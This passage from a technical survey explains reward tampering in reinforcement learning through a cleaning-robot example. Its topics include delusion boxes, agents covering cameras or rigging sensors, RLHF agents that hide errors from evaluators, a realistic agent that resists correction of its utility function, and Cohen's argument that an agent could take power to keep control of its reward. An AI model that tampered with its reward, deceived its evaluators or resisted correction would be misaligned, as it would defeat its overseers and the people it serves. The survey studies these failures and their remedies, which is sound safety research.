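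Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a general version of this remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting its program, from tampering with its input. An agent tampers with the input if it changes how the input relates to task-relevant features of the world, beyond the range the designer intended. Holding a picture in front of a camera counts, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

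In their example, an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can see only four squares, and it can visit a special square to stick a small picture of a diamond over part of its lens. It earns the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

A history-based reward can always prevent this if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. As an earlier section showed, a function of the full history can reward the agent for following one policy and no other. On the grid, it would reward the agent only for taking one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues suggest this may be impractical, because a designer who knew the right policy could usually just program it.

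They would prefer a function that recognises a completed task and leaves the agent to find an efficient method. The rule against covering the lens partly does this, because it bans one action and lets the robot work out how to clean the floor. But the designer has to know about the photograph in advance. If the robot could also fake a clean image by pointing its camera at a poster on the wall, the rule would have to ban that too.

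### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents that can give themselves any input they like. A "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent and replaces each observation o with d(o). The agent chooses the program d as part of its action. At first, the box passes every observation on unchanged.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents modelled on AIXI, the ideal agent described in an earlier section. All four assign value to histories, but they differ in what they value in a history and in how much weight they give to the future.

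| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, as soon as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let p be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box earns at least p per step. Not using it earns at most p r̄ + (1 − p), because the agent could at best earn 1 per step if there were no box. The first amount is larger when

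p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expected 0.7 per step from honest work would therefore use the box by the time it was about 77% sure that it had one.

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step of delay, so it uses the box when faking success is quicker. If the box can display success in one step and the real work takes four, the agent uses the box as long as the box has more than a 1/8 chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to replace its observations of a complicated world with a sequence it can predict, much like the agent in front of a blank wall in the second section.

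The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect that an agent that has to learn its environment would behave similarly. They present most of these results as arguments rather than fully proved theorems.

All four agents calculate utility from their histories, so calculating it that way is not enough to make an agent deceive itself. The first three can produce the histories they value largely without the outside world, but the fourth, the knowledge-seeking agent, cannot. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, a knowledge-seeking robot would clean the floor only if it could learn something from it, and its curiosity might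 lead it to do things its owner did not want.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs the box to replace only its reward, so it can still see everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. This matters if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the box will supply the maximum reward for as long as the agent is there to program it. The wiki page *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

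### Rewarding beliefs instead of images

The second remedy that Everitt and colleagues discuss comes from Hibbard's work on utilities defined through the agent's model. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input, so observations affect the reward only as evidence. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is the probability it assigns to the floor being clean. If it covers its lens with the photograph and waits, it knows the floor is still dirty and earns 0. If it scrubs three times, it still earns 2.125 on average.

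This works only if the robot's model is accurate. If the model treated every clean image as proof of a clean floor, the photograph would earn 3 again. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than this, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and trying to dry one's hair with it. But a mistake about the floor behind the photograph may have no such obvious consequence, since no later image would reveal it.

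The photograph causes another problem if the robot learns its belief state by being trained to predict images. Once the photograph is up, every future image will show a clean floor whatever the floor's real condition, so keeping track of the floor doesn't improve the robot's predictions. Everitt and colleagues note that this kind of training gives an agent reason to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. In their grid, the agent can remove the fake diamonds, so it does have a reason to track the real ones. Designers can also encourage an agent to keep checking by rewarding it only when it is clear that the task is complete.

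The reward function must be able to read the belief state too. One model may represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stayed the same, switching models would reverse which state it rewards. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current model, even when more training would improve it.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this incentive with an agent that plans as if its present model will choose all its future actions. They show that this agent has no reason to influence its future models if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent may still find belief states that the reward function misinterprets, so the designer also has to make sure the function interprets them correctly.

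The belief state summarises the history, so a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based reward can. Using the belief state only shortens the reward function's input.

### Misleading images from a working camera

Alexander Turner's *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019), also published as *against rewards over observations*, leaves aside wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. It considers an agent that cares about the distant future, can calculate an optimal policy and sees only part of its environment. Turner argues that if the reward depends only on the latest observation, there may be no reward function for which most optimal policies behave well.

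Suppose the robot has no photograph but can pull a rug over the dirt in one step. The camera then accurately shows a tidy floor with a rug on it. If the reward counts tidy images, the rug earns 3 and scrubbing earns 2.125, and the proof about sequences of images applies as before. Everitt and colleagues might also call this input tampering, since the rug changes how the image relates to the dirt, but that label doesn't change which plan earns more.

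Rohin Shah gives a similar example in a comment on the post. A designer wants a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for seeing blue. This may work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a paintbrush and blue paint. Shah sees Turner's argument as a more general version of the wireheading argument. It applies to any agent capable enough to find a plan its designer did not intend, even if the agent can't wirehead.

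Turner concludes that one cannot judge a reward function without knowing the environment, but he lists several qualifications. Richer observations probably reduce the problem. If the agent can see the full state of a deterministic environment with finitely many states, some Markov reward makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. The argument also does not apply to methods that use more information than a reward for each observation, such as asking people to compare whole sequences of observations.

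The post shows how a suitable reward could fail to exist, but it does not prove that this happens in any realistic environment. In the small room example, no reward makes scrubbing the only best policy. The example also shows that grading whole sequences, which allows a wider range of behaviour, may still not be enough. The person comparing the sequences would need information besides the images, such as a record of the robot's actions.

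One reader suggested making the reward a function of the agent's model of the world. Turner doubted that specifying the right part of the model would be much easier than specifying the right objective, and he knew of no real progress towards an agent that would maximise the number of diamonds in the physical universe. The reader was more optimistic, because neural networks had already learned some concepts that people recognise.

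### The signal and what it stands for

Rewarding the true state may not avoid these problems. Suppose someone with a reliable view of the world sends the agent a high number whenever the world is in good condition, and the agent learns from experience how to earn it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent's observations could never show it that the reward was about the world rather than the signal.

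Their example is a magic box whose screen correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with two models, both of which fit all the data so far. In the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera sees.

The agent can test these models by placing a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It will receive the number on the paper as its reward, because its reward comes from the camera. This refutes the distal model, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

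Cohen explains most of the assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* adds the last one listed.

1. The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
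3. It does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper. The other two lead to a much worse outcome, in which the agent competes with people for all the available energy so that it can protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference.

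A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, and the test takes one step that earns nothing. If the proximal model is correct, the agent can then earn 1 per step by controlling the camera's input. If the agent gives the proximal model probability ε and has N steps left, testing is worthwhile when

0.3ε(N − 1) > 0.7.

The test is worth running if at least six steps are left when ε = 1/2, but only if more than about 2.3 billion are left when ε is one in a billion.

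The argument therefore does not apply to every agent. Cohen thinks a chess program would violate the third assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a model that includes Earth and a computer running the game. Chess moves that test the second model would also be hard to find. An agent that acts in the wider world must already understand computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

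The interviewers suggested showing the agent during training that a number on a piece of paper does not count. An operator could press a button whenever the reward was wrong. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt the model "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data equally well. This model is slightly more complex than the original proximal model. Enough such changes might make the agent dismiss the proximal model, and Cohen said he would like people to study whether that could work.

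Another suggestion was to protect the wiring. Cohen thinks that securing the reward is already very difficult and would require taking over the world, because people would switch off an agent that tried anything less. An interviewer also asked why the agent wouldn't simply edit its own code. Cohen answered that this wouldn't help an agent whose goal is to control what the camera sees, and that people could still shut down an agent that had only altered its own memory. The interviewer was not fully persuaded, because editing a line of code seemed much easier than taking over the world.

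Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this outcome and their concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only its near-term reward, so in the calculation above, an agent that cared about only the next five steps would not run the test. An imitation learner copies what a person would do instead of maximising a reward. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better actions in a set of ordinary ones, which makes extreme plans unlikely. A risk-averse agent avoids plans that might turn out badly. An agent using inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and he thinks it could be safe.

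The argument concerns agents that have to learn what their reward depends on, so it does not cover the cleaning robot, which knows its reward function. It also assumes that the agent tries to maximise the reward it receives instead of treating that reward as evidence about what its designer wants. The next section discusses this distinction.

### Feedback from a person who sees only the observations

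In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to do what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the agent can see the full state but the people comparing the examples cannot.

Let s be a sequence of states and G(s) its true return. The person sees only a sequence of observations o and has a belief B(s|o) about what really happened. They estimate the return as

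Ĝ(o) = Σₛ B(s|o) G(s)

and prefer o to another sequence o′ with probability σ(β[Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′)]). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a larger β makes the person's choices more consistent. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons lead the algorithm to learn

G_obs(s) = Ĝ(O(s)),

up to a constant, where O(s) is what the person sees when s occurs. The agent therefore learns to do whatever looks best to the person.

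If the person watches only the cleaning robot's images, G_obs is a function of images alone, so by the earlier proof, no belief about the images can make scrubbing the only best policy. A person who distrusts three clean images in a row will only teach the robot to wait before covering its lens. Lang and colleagues note that the feedback would be correct if the person knew exactly which policy the robot was following and reasoned perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic.

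Two kinds of error can occur. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the person overrates the agent's runs, counting runs they underrate as 0. The underestimation error E⁻ is the reverse. If J is the true expected return and J_obs is the expected value of G_obs, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with one that maximizes the true expected return, J. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it has both a higher E⁺, the average amount by which the human overestimates the return, and a higher J_obs, the average return the human believes the agent achieved. It shows "overjustification" if both E⁻, the average underestimate, and J are lower. This usually means that the agent sacrifices real value to make a better impression. For example, a PhD student could spend a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they had done,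 leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

If RLHF leads to a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. It has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J. By the equation above, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, so it has a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than the optimal policy. A higher E⁺ makes it a case of deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ makes it a case of overjustification.

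The photograph meets both definitions. Suppose the person thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the clean images in a run are genuine and a 0.2 probability that they come from a photograph over a dirty floor.

| Plan | J | E⁺ | E⁻ | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub three times | 2.125 | 0 | 0.425 | 1.7 |
| Cover, then wait twice | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The photograph raises E⁺ and J_obs and lowers E⁻ and J. It meets the second definition even though it gives the person no information, because that definition compares only the two averages.

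### When the true return can be recovered

A learning algorithm that knows what the person believes might correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues show exactly how much the feedback then reveals. Even with unlimited comparisons, the algorithm can't distinguish G from G + G′ + c if c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions:

- G′ is the return of some reward function on states.
- The average of G′ under the person's beliefs is 0 for every sequence of observations they might see.

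They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only 0, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

This can fail in a version of the room with only one step. When the image is clean, there is a 0.8 probability that the floor is clean and a 0.2 probability that the image shows the photograph and the floor is dirty. The true reward is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for the photograph, so the person values the image at 0.8. But they would give it the same value if a clean floor were worth 0 and the photograph were worth 4, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The feedback is the same for both sets of rewards, and an algorithm that settled on the second would teach the robot to cover its lens. In longer runs, the person's beliefs about different sequences of images give the algorithm more equations, which may remove the ambiguity.

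Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two small software tasks in which a simulated person saw only a log. In one, the agent could install CUDA, a package for graphics cards, and could hide any error messages. In the other, it could install the Python package NumPy and choose between a log that showed only errors and a long one that the person disliked. The person's belief about an empty log determined what the agent learned.

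| Task and the person's belief when the log says nothing | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% sure the agent hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA: 90% sure the agent hid a failure | Installs without hiding errors | Skips CUDA (optimal) |
| NumPy: 90% sure the installation worked | Skips NumPy | Installs with the short log (optimal) |
| NumPy: 10% sure the installation worked | Installs with the long log | Installs with the short log (optimal) |

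The feedback determines the return in the NumPy task but not in the CUDA task, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide errors. Lang and colleagues attribute the one success on the CUDA task to luck. Their experiments also gave the algorithm the person's exact beliefs, which no developer would have.

If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that affect the reward. If some ambiguity remains, the algorithm may infer a return that fits the feedback but leads to even worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

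Other remedies give the person more information. They could question the AI about what they cannot see, although the developers would need a way to get accurate answers from it and translate them into terms people understand. Developers could also combine many judgements based on partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few based on the full state, which are harder to collect. For the cleaning robot, this would mean sending someone into the room now and then to look at the floor.

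## What does the agent take its own goal to be?

Suppose a sensor under the floorboards sends the cleaning robot a 1 whenever the floor is clean, and the robot discovers a test switch on the receiver. Holding the switch down makes the receiver output 1 at every step, even if the floor is dirty. The photograph in the previous section changed what the camera showed, but the switch produces the reward signal directly. Whether the robot uses the switch depends on what it is trying to achieve.

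An agent that computes its own reward may still not know its goal. In Barto's picture of an animal, the reward mechanism lies outside the learning component, which receives only a number. A robot that can read its own scoring program also knows which histories score well. But if the program returns the probability that the floor is clean, the robot could be pursuing either high numbers or a clean floor. Researchers have given several accounts of what such an agent pursues, and these lead to different predictions about the switch.

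| What the agent pursues | What it does when it finds the switch |
|---|---|
| The signal itself | Holds the switch down for as long as it can |
| A utility function it already knows | Ignores the switch, unless that function values the signal |
| A hidden value that the signal is evidence of | Ignores the switch, if it understands that the signal no longer carries information |
| Whatever training has led it to pursue | Depends largely on whether it found the switch during training |
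| Goals it chooses for itself | May use the switch until the result stops exceeding its expectations |

### When the signal is the goal

Using the switch would be wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. The paper classes wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly specified reward. A better reward function would help in other cases of reward hacking, where the reward measures what its designer built it to measure but this is a poor guide to what the designer wanted. It would not help against an agent that controls the measurement, so the paper concludes that preventing wireheading requires designs in which the agent cannot gain that control.

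*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents modelled on AIXI, includes something like the delusion box from the previous section. An agent on a grid can visit a tile that lets it alter its sensors so that every later percept contains the largest reward the program can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. Using the tile is rational for an agent whose goal is to maximise the reward signal.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, discusses a similar view of people and animals called nativism. It identifies reward with the signals that things like food, sex and injury trigger innately. This fits learning theory well because the signals are simple and their causes are fixed. But it turns science and love into mere means of getting more of these signals, and it implies that the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. People instead regard compulsive doomscrolling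 as a problem, and can resist it on reflection. A nativist could reply that few people have ever had such a button, and that the rats that had one used it. That reply does not explain why many people refuse even to try a drug they know to be highly addictive.

An agent may want the signal without knowing what determines it, like the agent in the previous section that tested its reward with a piece of paper. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes an agent that would not run such a test, because it judges each plan by whichever of its plausible models predicts the least reward. If one of those models predicts that seizing control of the reward would displease the operators and earn little, the agent leaves the reward alone. But it still wants the signal, and if it ruled out that model, it would lose this reason to hold back.

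### Judging the future by the present goal

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) describes observation-utility maximisers. Like Heinisch's version of AIXI, these agents have a utility function U over histories instead of a reward signal. The history records that the robot held down the switch, so U can give the resulting string of 1s no value. But U could also value a history by the number of 1s in it. As explained earlier, such a function can fit almost any behaviour, so we can't predict what the robot will do just from knowing that it maximises one.

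The robot might also be able to rewrite U. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The paper compares three agents that differ in how they evaluate this choice.

Suppose the robot's program uses the history-based reward from the first section, which gives 1 for a clean image if the robot has never covered its lens. With three steps left, the robot could scrub and, in the same step, edit the program to return 1 for every history. After the edit, it would have no reason to scrub again, so suppose it would wait. The table shows how each agent values the edit if it plans to scrub at all three steps.

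| Agent | Judges results by | Expects its later actions to come from | Scrub, no edit | Scrub and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The edited program | Its present plan | 2.125 | 3 |
| Ignorant | The present program | Its present plan | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| Realistic | The present program | The robot it will be after the edit | 2.125 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent's 1.5 comes from scrubbing once, which works with probability 1/2 and, if it works, earns 1 at each of the three steps. Everitt and colleagues prove the same pattern for agents that run forever and have utilities between 0 and 1. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), by making its utility function return 1 for everything. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that utility. An ignorant agent is indifferent to editing itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

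A realistic agent may edit itself, but every action it then takes is still optimal by its original utility function. An edit that would lead to a worse action later has lower expected utility, so an optimal agent does not make it. Hibbard had already proved that an agent judging by its present utility function will not change that function, assuming that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. They note that Hibbard's statement also holds for the ignorant agent, which has no reason either to edit itself or to refrain.

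This result protects the utility function but not its input. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program whose utility is the reward it receives. A realistic version would not replace its utility function, because its later self would then play worse chess. But the result doesn't rule out the program tampering with the software that runs the board to make that software report wins. A realistic robot whose program adds up the signals from the floor sensor would likewise leave the program alone and hold down the test switch.

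A realistic agent would also resist a designer who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designer wanted the function to change as the agent learned, the agent would have reason to remove its own ability to learn. Certainty about its goal therefore protects the agent from self-deception but also makes the goal hard to correct.

### The signal as evidence

De Font-Reaulx starts from a conflict between two roles of reward. In standard reinforcement learning, reward teaches the agent and is also what the agent tries to maximise. Its role as a teacher is clearest in temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates the value V of a situation s after the agent moves to s′ and receives reward r:

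δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese, with r = 1. If both start with a value of 0, δ is 1, so the sound now has a value of 1 and predicts something good. A signal that drives this kind of learning has to be simple enough for innate machinery to produce. People's goals may be much more sophisticated, such as finding the truth or raising happy children.

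De Font-Reaulx resolves the conflict by treating reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where the signal from the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away an object is. That estimate is about the object, not the retina.

Formally, a parameter θ that the agent can't observe determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each step. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on θ, and it updates its beliefs b(θ) by Bayes' rule:

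b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) b_old(θ).

The agent then values each situation by averaging over the possible values of θ. In the standard theory, the signal always equals basic value and the agent knows this. A forum comment by paul dfr calls that reading of reward "constitutive" and the alternative "evidential".

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less. To put numbers on this, suppose the donut's basic value is either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Eating one brings pleasure with probability 0.8 if the value is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0. The label is three times as likely if the value is 0 as if it is 1.

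| Evidence | Probability that the donut's value is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Pleasure from eating a donut | 2/3 |
| The same pleasure, then the label | 2/5 |
| Pleasure from an electrode | 1/2 |

The label changes what the person wants, even though it is not a reward signal. The electrode produces pleasure whatever the donut is worth, so someone who knows about the electrode learns nothing about the donut from the pleasure.

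The agent does not have to use Bayes' rule. Ordinary TD learning, with the observation o in place of the reward, still converges to the right values in small problems where the agent can keep a separate estimate for each state. De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for this, that the signal be unbiased:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′),

where θ* is the true parameter. Random errors then average out, but systematic ones do not. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the agent's basic value is healthy eating, but its signal responds to sugar. If an apple were worth 0.8 and a donut 0.2, but their average signals were 0.3 and 0.9, TD learning would settle on the signals' averages and prefer the donut, however long the agent kept eating both.

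A Bayesian agent could correct for its sweet tooth if it knew about it. Otherwise, it would have to decide whether it values health and has a misleading signal or values sugar and has an accurate one. If both hypotheses predict the same signals, no amount of eating will change their relative probabilities. This is like Kosoy's example of two worlds that produce the same observations. A person who misjudges a distance can check by touching the object, but it is less clear what could serve as an independent check on basic value.

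De Font-Reaulx takes basic value to be whatever quantity regulates motivation in the mind, and does not claim that anything in the world has to correspond to it. So one could explain the behaviour of Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, even if nothing is holy. But the convergence results assume that θ* exists. If nothing in the world determines θ*, something in Kurt's mind must. Otherwise, there is no fact about whether his signals mislead him.

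Several earlier works contain parts of this view. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem in which a robot and a person both receive reward according to the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. Their best joint behaviour therefore includes the person teaching and the robot actively learning. Unlike in de Font-Reaulx's work, the hidden value belongs to the person rather than the agent.

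*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the reward an agent observes from the true reward. For example, a sensory error may cause an agent to observe the maximum reward in a state whose true reward is low. The paper finds that standard methods do badly with such errors, even when the agent tries to compensate for them. Giving the agent other sources of information can sometimes solve the problem completely, and making it choose partly at random can limit the damage.

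*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* applies the idea to people. Someone who tastes escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, and enjoys them takes the enjoyment as evidence that escamoles are good. Ordinary facts, such as the calorie count on a label, can also affect beliefs about values.

The comment by paul dfr concludes that an agent unsure whether its signals are accurate has reason to avoid irreversible actions, because it may later find that it was wrong about what is valuable. The realistic agent described earlier has no such reason, because it has no doubts about its utility function.

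### When the agent can choose its evidence

De Font-Reaulx says that a rational agent of this kind will not wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately generating misleading evidence about its own target. The electrode in the donut example shows why, but only for an agent that takes into account where a signal comes from. An agent that takes every signal at face value may want to produce favourable evidence.

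Dewey also proposed an agent that learns its utility function. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, this agent assigns probabilities to different utility functions and judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign in that future. If it can influence its later beliefs about its goal, it can look for a future in which the goal seems easy to satisfy.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows how far this can go. The agent takes one action, ends up in a state s and receives a reward r. It treats r as the true utility of s, so it rules out every utility function u with u(s) ≠ r. All the functions that remain give s the value r, and so does their average:

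Σ_u C(u | s, r) u(s) = r,

where C gives the agent's beliefs about its utility function. The agent thinks of reward as evidence, but it makes the same choices as an agent that maximises reward.

The paper illustrates this with chess. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. Losing is worth −1 under one utility function, u₁, and 1 under another, u₂. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to u₁ and 1/3 to u₂. It can also rig its sensor to report 1.

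| Plan | Value if the agent takes the report at face value | Value if it ignores the rigged report |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Lose and rig the sensor | 1 | −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3 |

In the first column, losing with a report of 1 seems to prove that u₂ is correct, so the agent loses on purpose. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this kind of manipulation, in which an agent's present values lead it to interfere with the process meant to give it new ones.

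Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to limit which actions the agent may take. The agent has a second set of beliefs, B(r|s), about which reward it will actually receive in each state. It may take an action only if every state that could result satisfies

B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every r.

In the example, the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1, so B gives this report a probability of 1. But according to C, a lost game has only a 1/3 chance of being worth 1. Because B and C disagree, the agent is not allowed to rig the sensor in this way. Its remaining actions can still teach it about its goal, but it cannot predict which way its beliefs will move. Similarly, deciding to look in a fridge should not make someone more confident that there is milk inside, although seeing milk should.

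A simulation of the rule had 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The agent that maximised reward always chose the setting that reported the maximum, 3. The agent that followed the rule worked out suitable beliefs about its utility from two states in which the designers knew the sensor was accurate. In most versions of the test, the rule then restricted it to states with an accurate sensor.

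The theory covers only a single action and a single reward, and it leaves open how to choose the set of possible utility functions. Another solution would be to tell the agent how each form of tampering changes the signal, so that it could discount the altered signal, as in the electrode example. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem directly, but fear that these effects are too hard to specify. De Font-Reaulx's claim assumes that the agent already has this knowledge or can acquire it.

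### Reward as a cause of the agent's habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner rejects the assumption that a trained agent must be pursuing reward in any form. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes his two main claims. The first is that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. The second is that reward is part of a mechanism that changes the agent's network, making some ways of thinking more likely in future, and does not express how good an outcome is.

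A simplified training rule shows how this could affect the switch. Suppose the robot holds the switch down for a whole three-step run with probability p, and otherwise scrubs. Holding the switch earns 3 and scrubbing earns 2.125. Training adjusts the log-odds of holding the switch, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to

p(1 − p)(3 − 2.125).

If p is 1/2, this is about 0.22. If p is one in a million, it is 250,000 times smaller, and if p is 0, it is 0. Training can therefore produce a robot that scrubs reliably and has never learned to use the switch, even if it later finds out the switch exists. But whenever p is above 0, the adjustment favours the switch. In a small environment that an agent explores completely, most reinforcement learning algorithms eventually produce behaviour that maximises reward.

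The post that quotes Turner agrees with him but restates his position more narrowly, as the claim that training a policy with current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. It adds that the ones who do pursue reward are the researchers who design these methods, since they want systems that score well. A reader replied that the restatement was not strictly narrower, because it concerned the reward function used in training, whereas Turner's main point, as the reader understood it, was that an AI would not seek the number its reward module outputs. The post's author conceded that this was probably right, and thought both claims likely to hold up to roughly human levels of capability, but not necessarily beyond.

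The post also describes an agent that tampers with its score without valuing it. Alien scientists train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the person's brain after each wrong answer. The person notices that someone has left the answers in view and copies them to avoid surgery. The aliens conclude that the training has worked. The reader objected that the captive, unlike an AI, had goals before the training began. The example still shows that an agent can tamper without wanting reward, which matters if an AI acquires other goals partway through training.

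Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives a human example in *Reward Function Design*. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but they plan with a learned value function, which predicts how good each plan is and rates taking the drug as bad. Some people even take medication, such as naltrexone, that makes the drug less rewarding. In effect, they edit their reward function to agree with their present values. Like the realistic agent, they judge the change by the values they already have.

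Even so, a learned agent might not avoid the switch. Byrnes expects continued training to bring an agent's motivations closer to its reward function, including the function's errors, which can lead to wireheading. Stopping training early might prevent this, but the agent's motivations would then depend on what it happened to experience first.

### Agents that choose their own goals

De Font-Reaulx contrasts nativism with a goal-based view, for which he cites the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield (2019). On this view, reward is achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children do well. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster, cites the same work for the more radical possibility that reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice and people have no reward functions.

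The goal-based view explains why people do not simply seek pleasure, but it leads to a regress. If people learn new goals, something has to determine which goals are worth learning, and that standard would itself be a goal. Evidentialism stops the regress with basic value, which stays fixed while the agent's estimates of it change. De Font-Reaulx also objects to the goal-based view because proving a theorem and tasting sugar play very different roles in the mind, so one account of reward may not fit both.

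*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) stops the regress with a fixed rule for choosing goals. The agent gives itself a reward of 1 whenever it is in a goal state g and 0 otherwise. It chooses g through a second decision process that depends on its own condition, including what it has learned so far. A good rule should lead the agent to many different goals, move it on quickly once it has achieved one, and reuse calculations it already makes. The rule should also be hard for the agent to game by deceiving itself, and should not depend on details such as whether the state includes hunger.

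His proposal is to choose goals by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of future TD errors. Let V_g be the true value of pursuing g and V̂_g the agent's present estimate of it. Each error is

δₜ = R_g(sₜ) + γV̂_g(sₜ₊₁) − V̂_g(sₜ).

When the agent adds up the discounted errors, each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the estimates stay fixed during the calculation and remain bounded, the sum is

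U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s).

The agent therefore prefers goals that will turn out better than it expects. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can stay at a goal once it gets there. Arriving after k steps is then worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ.

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away and already mastered | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten steps away and underestimated | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
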